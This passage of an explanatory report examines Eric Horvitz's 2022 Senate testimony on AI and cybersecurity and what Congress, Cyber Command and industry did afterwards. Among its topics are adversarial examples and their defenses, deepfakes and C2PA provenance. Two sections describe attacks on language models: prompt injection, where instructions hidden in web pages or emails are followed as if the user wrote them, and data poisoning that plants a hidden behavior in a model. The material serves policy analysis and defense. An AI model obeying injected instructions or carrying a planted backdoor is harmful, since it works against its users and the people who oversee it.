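Horvitz then quoted the NSCAI's judgment that the threat was "not hypothetical" and that attacks were already affecting commercial systems. This support is weaker than it appears because he was a member of the commission, which had relied partly on Microsoft, his employer. NSCAI's *Defending America in the AI Era* cites case studies from a catalog of attacks that Microsoft helped to create. It also reports that only three of 28 organizations had the right tools, a figure that almost certainly comes from the Microsoft survey. Horvitz added that Microsoft's security team had seen an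 "uptick" in such attacks over five years, again citing the survey. But the survey's interviews covered how organizations were preparing for attacks, not how often attacks occurred.

Lohn was more cautious, writing to the Senate Armed Services Committee that there were few openly reported cases of direct attacks on AI algorithms outside a laboratory, and that nobody yet knew how susceptible real systems were. He expected attacks to come once AI had proved its value on the battlefield. He told the senators that military systems, unlike most commercial products, have a natural adversary trying to fool them.

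Moore told the Senate Armed Services Committee panel that he had experienced poisoning himself, in attacks on Google's systems. Five years earlier the idea had been "kind of science fiction-y", he said, "but it has happened to me". He gave no details. His account is compatible with Lohn's, since Lohn had access only to public information and companies have little reason to publicize such attacks.

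Later research mostly supports Lohn's caution about laboratory attacks. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) acknowledges that many of the settings researchers study can be criticized as "rather artificial", though even these problems are hard to solve. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) goes further, arguing that for an attacker who can get into the network, an ordinary cyberattack on an AI system is often more practical than a mathematical one. On that view, the supply chain problems that Horvitz covered in a single paragraph deserved more of the senators' attention than the stop sign example.

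### Defenses and their limits

Horvitz listed several defenses against adversarial examples. The most direct is to generate such examples and add them, correctly labeled, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits, and its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they added random noise to the training images instead, the error rate stayed near 90%. Even the improved network had an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers, so a user couldn't rely on low confidence as a warning.

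Another defense is to check each input for signs of tampering before the model processes it. This helps against known attacks, but an attacker who learns how the check works can try to design inputs that pass it.

Horvitz also mentioned changing the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimize. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set up training as a contest:

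minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the network's loss, or error, and plays the same role as J above. For each training image x, an imaginary attacker looks for the allowed change δ that causes the largest loss. Training then adjusts θ to reduce that loss, and the two steps repeat. Against the strongest attacks the researchers tried, the resulting networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small color photographs. The researchers nevertheless concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach".

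Five years later, Horvitz was less hopeful. He called this work promising but wrote that the problem persisted because of "the large space of inputs". A grayscale image of just 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take about 10^1,888 forms, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. The contest method avoids this problem only for the changes its designers allow. Mądry and colleagues allowed small adjustments to each pixel, which would not cover a rotated skin scan, let alone ransomware with game code attached. Horvitz therefore wanted continued research and regular red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

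### Prompt injection and poisoned language models

Horvitz's statement does not mention prompt injection, the best-known attack on today's AI systems. The term dates from September 2022, four months after the hearing. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, so if an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, the model may follow them as though they came from the user. The danger grows when the model can also send messages, open files or spend money.

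Prompt injection fits Horvitz's broad definition of an adversarial example, an input that makes a system malfunction. It is more like his cruder examples than the panda image, because the attacker can write it in plain English. The closest example Horvitz gave the senators was sounds hidden in a voice command, which make a speech system register what the attacker wants instead of what its owner said.

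Poisoning has also become a problem for language models, which learn from huge amounts of text that nobody has read in full. In October 2025, Anthropic and two British institutes reported that a few hundred poisoned documents could plant a hidden behavior in a model, and that doing so in larger models did not take noticeably more. Attackers may not need to control a fixed share of the training data, then, though the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

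The integrity checks that Horvitz recommended would not stop this kind of poisoning. A matching hash proves that nobody has altered a file since its publisher listed the hash, but the data may have been harmful from the start.

Official guidance now addresses much of what Horvitz described. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a standard vocabulary for the field. NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes ways to limit the damage. In May 2025 the National Security Agency and its partners advised organizations to track where their training data comes from and to use digital signatures to verify changes to it, which addresses Horvitz's complaint about version control. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025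 that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, because language models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. It urged designers to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

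## What did he ask for, how was it received, and what came of it?

Horvitz ended each of the four main parts of his written statement with a list of recommendations, 21 in all. He gave the senators five in his prepared oral remarks. The table groups the written recommendations by purpose rather than by his headings.

| Purpose | Written | What he asked for in writing | What he asked for aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
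| Research | 5 | Research on AI for defense and on trustworthy AI, shared benchmarks, federal centers of excellence, military participation in competitions | Core research, including red-teaming |
| Training and awareness | 4 | Education for security and AI staff, and more awareness in the Defense Department of both offensive and adversarial AI | Training in the special weaknesses of AI systems |
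| Sharing between sectors | 2 | Partnerships and formal networks for exchanging data, experience and news of attacks | Incentives for such partnerships |
| Secure development | 5 | Basic security hygiene, integrity checks on data and software, security reviews of AI projects, joint work by AI and security teams, more robust algorithms | AI systems designed to handle adversarial attacks, and protection throughout a project's life |
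| Fabricated media | 5 | A national task force, certified records of where media came from, a review of how fabrications could disrupt military decisions, research on disinformation campaigns | Nothing |

Most of these recommendations were hard to disagree with but also hard to check, because a goal like raising awareness has no clear endpoint. A few were specific enough to check. Horvitz wanted Congress to pass a specific bill on deepfakes, and the Defense Department to require security reviews of its AI projects and adopt standards for certifying media. He also wanted the government to carry out an NSCAI proposal for research on AI-enabled cyber defense at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research.

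Horvitz named no budget for his requests. The only figure for anything on his list came from Senator Rosen, who said the NSCAI had called for an extra $20 million for the DARPA work. She then asked how pattern recognition works, and Horvitz answered with the Ukrainian wiper story without discussing the money. Only Lohn offered his own estimate. When Senator Kelly pressed him, he guessed that reviving a DARPA hacking competition would cost tens of millions of dollars.

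### A friendly hearing

The subcommittee was receptive from the start. Before any witness spoke, Manchin complained that the department's direct investment in AI for cybersecurity "is lagging". Five senators asked questions, and none challenged a recommendation. Manchin closed by promising to work with Rounds on what they had learned, and said Congress and the government must be ready to "prioritize the necessary investments now".

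Rounds asked for a grade for the Defense Department's use of AI. Horvitz told the Senate Armed Services Committee panel that he would give most of the country "a D, maybe a C minus", given what AI could do, citing health care as an example. He was less critical of the department itself, which he said was catching up as energetically as any organization. Lohn was "not quite as pessimistic" and would not go as low as a D. He pointed out that the military has to use AI where adversaries are trying to interfere. Moore gave no grade but worried about seeing "just lots of talk" instead of a concerted effort.

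Horvitz also told Manchin that his one worry about the department was whether it could fit scientific advances into people's daily work, where "the devil is in the details". None of his 21 recommendations directly addresses that problem.

C4ISRNET, a military technology outlet, opened its report with the rivalry with China and Russia and the Pentagon's new chief digital and AI officer, a post that Moore had emphasized more than Horvitz. VentureBeat asked executives at two security companies, Darktrace and WatchGuard, and a consultant at Infosys about Horvitz's warning of AI-powered attacks. The executive at Darktrace, which sells AI defenses, advised companies to adopt them without waiting. The Infosys consultant thought companies should worry more about bad data getting into their models than about phishing.

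Neither outlet quoted anyone who disputed Horvitz's recommendations. The closest thing to substantive criticism remains Lohn's testimony at the same hearing, which gave a milder view of the threat. One reason for the lack of criticism may be that Horvitz asked Congress to spend money and federal agencies to change their habits, but his recommendations would have imposed no new duties on private companies, including Microsoft.

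### The outline that reappeared in law

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its annual defense bill on 16 June 2022, six weeks after the hearing. One provision required a five-year plan for adopting AI in the military's cyber operations. The provision remained in the bill after negotiations with the House and became law on 23 December. U.S. Congress' *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1554* (2022) begins by listing four kinds of work the plan must cover, three of which resemble the headings Horvitz announced at the start of his statement.

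| Horvitz's headings | Opening elements of section 1554 |
|---|---|
| Advancing cybersecurity with AI | Advancing the cybersecurity of the department's systems with AI |
| Uses of AI to power cyberattacks | Uses of AI for cyber effects operations |
| Vulnerabilities of AI systems to attacks | Assessing and mitigating the vulnerabilities of AI systems to attacks |
| Uses of AI in malign information operations | Defending against adversaries' AI-based cyberattacks |

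The first three rows match in order and nearly in wording, more closely than a shared interest in the subject would produce. They match less closely in substance, because "cyber effects operations" include American attacks on other countries' networks, whereas Horvitz was writing about what adversaries might do. In the fourth row, the law does cover enemy attacks but omits fabricated media.

In its report on the bill, *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022), the Senate Armed Services Committee explained the plan in the provision by citing the NSCAI's emphasis on AI in cyberspace and did not mention the hearing. The committee was also unhappy that a Pentagon program to bring AI to the military's regional and functional commands had nothing for US Cyber Command, which runs the military's network operations.

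Lohn had divided his opening remarks into defense, offense and the weaknesses of AI itself, so the categories were not unique to Horvitz. An analyst quoted in an article on CSET's website similarly saw two aims in the law, using AI to protect networks and protecting the AI. Most likely, committee staff already wanted a plan and borrowed the outline from Horvitz's statement, which they had just received. If so, Horvitz influenced the wording of section 1554 more than the decision to include it.

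The law was more demanding than his recommendations in one respect, because it required a schedule, cost estimates, measures of how far the military had adopted AI, and an assessment of what adversaries could do with AI over the next five years.

Congress also provided more money than the Pentagon had requested for items related to Horvitz's list, and the table shows some of these increases. The final figures come from MeriTalk, a government technology outlet, except the one for the NSCAI item, which comes from Lewis-Burke, a firm that represents universities in Washington.

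| Purpose | Senate committee, July 2022 | Final bill, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems for Cyber Command | $50 million | $50 million |
| NSCAI recommendations, through DARPA | $75 million | $75 million |
| University courses in cybersecurity and AI | $20 million | $20 million |
| Start-up grants for academic cyber research | $25 million | $10 million |

The committee hoped the last of these would pay for public datasets and standard test problems, which was close to Horvitz's request for shared benchmarks, but it was the one negotiators cut. The committee had also proposed $30 million for applying AI to cybersecurity problems and $10 million for automated red-teaming. All of these are authorizations, which set a purpose and a spending limit. Congress provides the money in separate appropriations laws.

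### What Cyber Command did next

Section 1554 gave Cyber Command and the Pentagon's chief information officer 270 days, until September 2023, to write the plan. Cyber Command produced a roadmap and in 2024 set up an AI task force inside the Cyber National Mission Force, its unit for operations against foreign hackers. The task force ran short pilots to find out which tools helped operators.

For fiscal 2026 the command asked for $5 million for a new project called Artificial Intelligence for Cyberspace Operations. Much of that money was for data standards, so that the command could label the data it collects and feed it to AI systems. Horvitz had asked for this kind of groundwork three years earlier, when he called for infrastructure to gather signals and train models on them. The $5 million was only part of the command's spending on AI, so comparing it with the $50 million from 2022 doesn't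 show a decline.

Outsiders can't judge the plan because the law called for a classified briefing to Congress. The senators evidently wanted more, and the same subcommittee held another hearing on 25 March 2025, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). Four months later Rounds introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2606* (2025), to make Cyber Command write a second roadmap by 1 August 2026, this time for working with industry. The bill roughly repeated Horvitz's request for partnerships between sectors, which Rounds had heard him make.

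Congress acted more slowly on his recommendations for secure development. In 2022 the committee proposed requiring suppliers of custom military software to list its components, which would help the department trace a compromised library. The FY2026 defense law, signed in December 2025, came closer to what he had asked for. It gave the department 180 days to write a policy for securing its AI systems against threats such as model tampering and prompt injection.

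### Competitions for machines that find flaws

Horvitz asked the Defense Department to take part in research and competitions on AI-enhanced attacks. Lohn made a more specific case, citing DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which fully automated systems defended themselves while breaking into one another. The systems relied more on hand-written rules than on machine learning. The winner, from Carnegie Mellon, played against some of the world's best human teams the next day and finished last, though it was ahead of some of them at times. DARPA never repeated the contest. Lohn said China had since held at least seven of its own.

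DARPA announced a successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2023. Competitors built systems that used language models and other tools to find flaws in widely used open-source software and fix them without human help. Google and Microsoft, which were both represented at the 2022 hearing, supported the contest, as did Anthropic and OpenAI.

In the August 2025 final, the seven systems together found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Team Atlanta, a group led by Georgia Tech, won the $4 million first prize, and DARPA had the finalists release their systems as open source.

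The contest is the clearest case of the government doing something the witnesses had asked for and getting a measurable result. Lohn deserves more credit for the idea than Horvitz, although no public evidence ties the contest to either man's testimony. The contest also did not address Lohn's main worry, the slow installation of patches. A machine that writes a patch within an hour speeds up only the writing, which was already faster than installation.

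### Fabricated media, from warning to evidence

Horvitz feared that adversaries would use deepfakes, audio or video fabricated with AI, to show leaders saying things they never said or to invent events that justify an attack. He also recommended that the Defense Department study how fabricated signals might mislead its own planners, through both intercepted communications and the news.

His main example was a March 2022 video in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy seemed to tell Ukrainians to surrender. Hackers placed it on a Ukrainian news site. The video was crude, Ukraine's government had already warned people to expect something like it, and Zelenskyy quickly answered with a real video. The case showed that someone would try this in wartime, but it was poor evidence that such fakes work.

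He also described the "liar's dividend," in which a guilty person can dismiss real footage as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. Horvitz cited research by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. In the version published in 2024, they reported that politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation won back some support when the scandal had been reported in text, but they found no such benefit when there was a video. Viewers' trust in video may have fallen since the experiments, as generated video has become much better and more common.

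His forecast of live impostors has proved the most accurate. He expected fabricated people, controlled by a human operator, to appear in video meetings with natural expressions and speech. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, who then chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious when the caller asked politically loaded questions, and ended the call. Earlier that year an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video meeting with fabricated colleagues. That case matches the forecast less closely, because police believed the criminals had prepared the footage in advance.

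### How a signed record works and fails

Horvitz thought that in the long run neither people nor AI would be able to tell real media from fabrications. His answer was digital content provenance, which certifies genuine material instead of trying to catch fakes. He described it to the senators as "non-AI technology, dealing with an AI outcome". He had a stake in it because he had helped develop an early version at Microsoft, and the company had helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition published its first technical standard in January 2022.

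Under that standard, a camera or editing program computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the image and puts it in a record that can also state when, how and with what device someone made the image. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the record, then recompute the hash to see whether the image has changed. A program that edits the image adds a new signed record that refers to the old one, so a viewer can follow the history back to the camera.

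If someone alters a signed image without recording the change, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. But a forger can remove the record entirely, for example by taking a screenshot. Nearly all other images online have no record either, so a missing record doesn't show whether an image is fake. Developers try to get around this by hiding a watermark in the image that leads back to a stored copy of the record.

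A valid signature also shows only that a particular device or program signed the file, not that its content is genuine. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen displaying a fake. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer found that one of its cameras could be made to sign an image it had not taken. The company then revoked the certificates it had issued.

Provenance could make the liar's dividend worse for some people. If audiences come to expect signed footage, a witness who films an atrocity on an old phone becomes easier to dismiss. The method works best for organizations that publish a lot and want people to trust what they publish, such as broadcasters and armed forces.

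### The task force that never met

The most specific request in Horvitz's statement was for Congress to pass the Deepfake Task Force Act, a bipartisan bill to bring officials and outside experts together to plan a national response to deepfakes, including the use of provenance. The Senate's homeland security committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

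Later defense policy included parts of the idea. CSET's *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker* lists a proposal for the FY2024 defense law to create a Pentagon prize competition for tools that watermark AI-generated material. The enacted law required the Defense Media Activity, which produces and distributes the military's official media, to teach a course on provenance and test open standards for it on official photographs and video. This came close to Horvitz's request that the department adopt such standards, but the law only required a pilot program. In January 2025 the National Security Agency and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts recommended the C2PA's signed records, while warning that they would not solve the problem on their own.

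Companies have gone further than the government. Adobe's editing software, OpenAI's image and video generators and Google's Pixel 10 phones all attach C2PA records. The weak point is now the platforms where people see the images and videos. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with its record intact to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and they had to click to open the description that said so. A California law signed the same month will require large platforms to show users these records from January 2027, and will forbid them from knowingly removing the records where keeping them is feasible.
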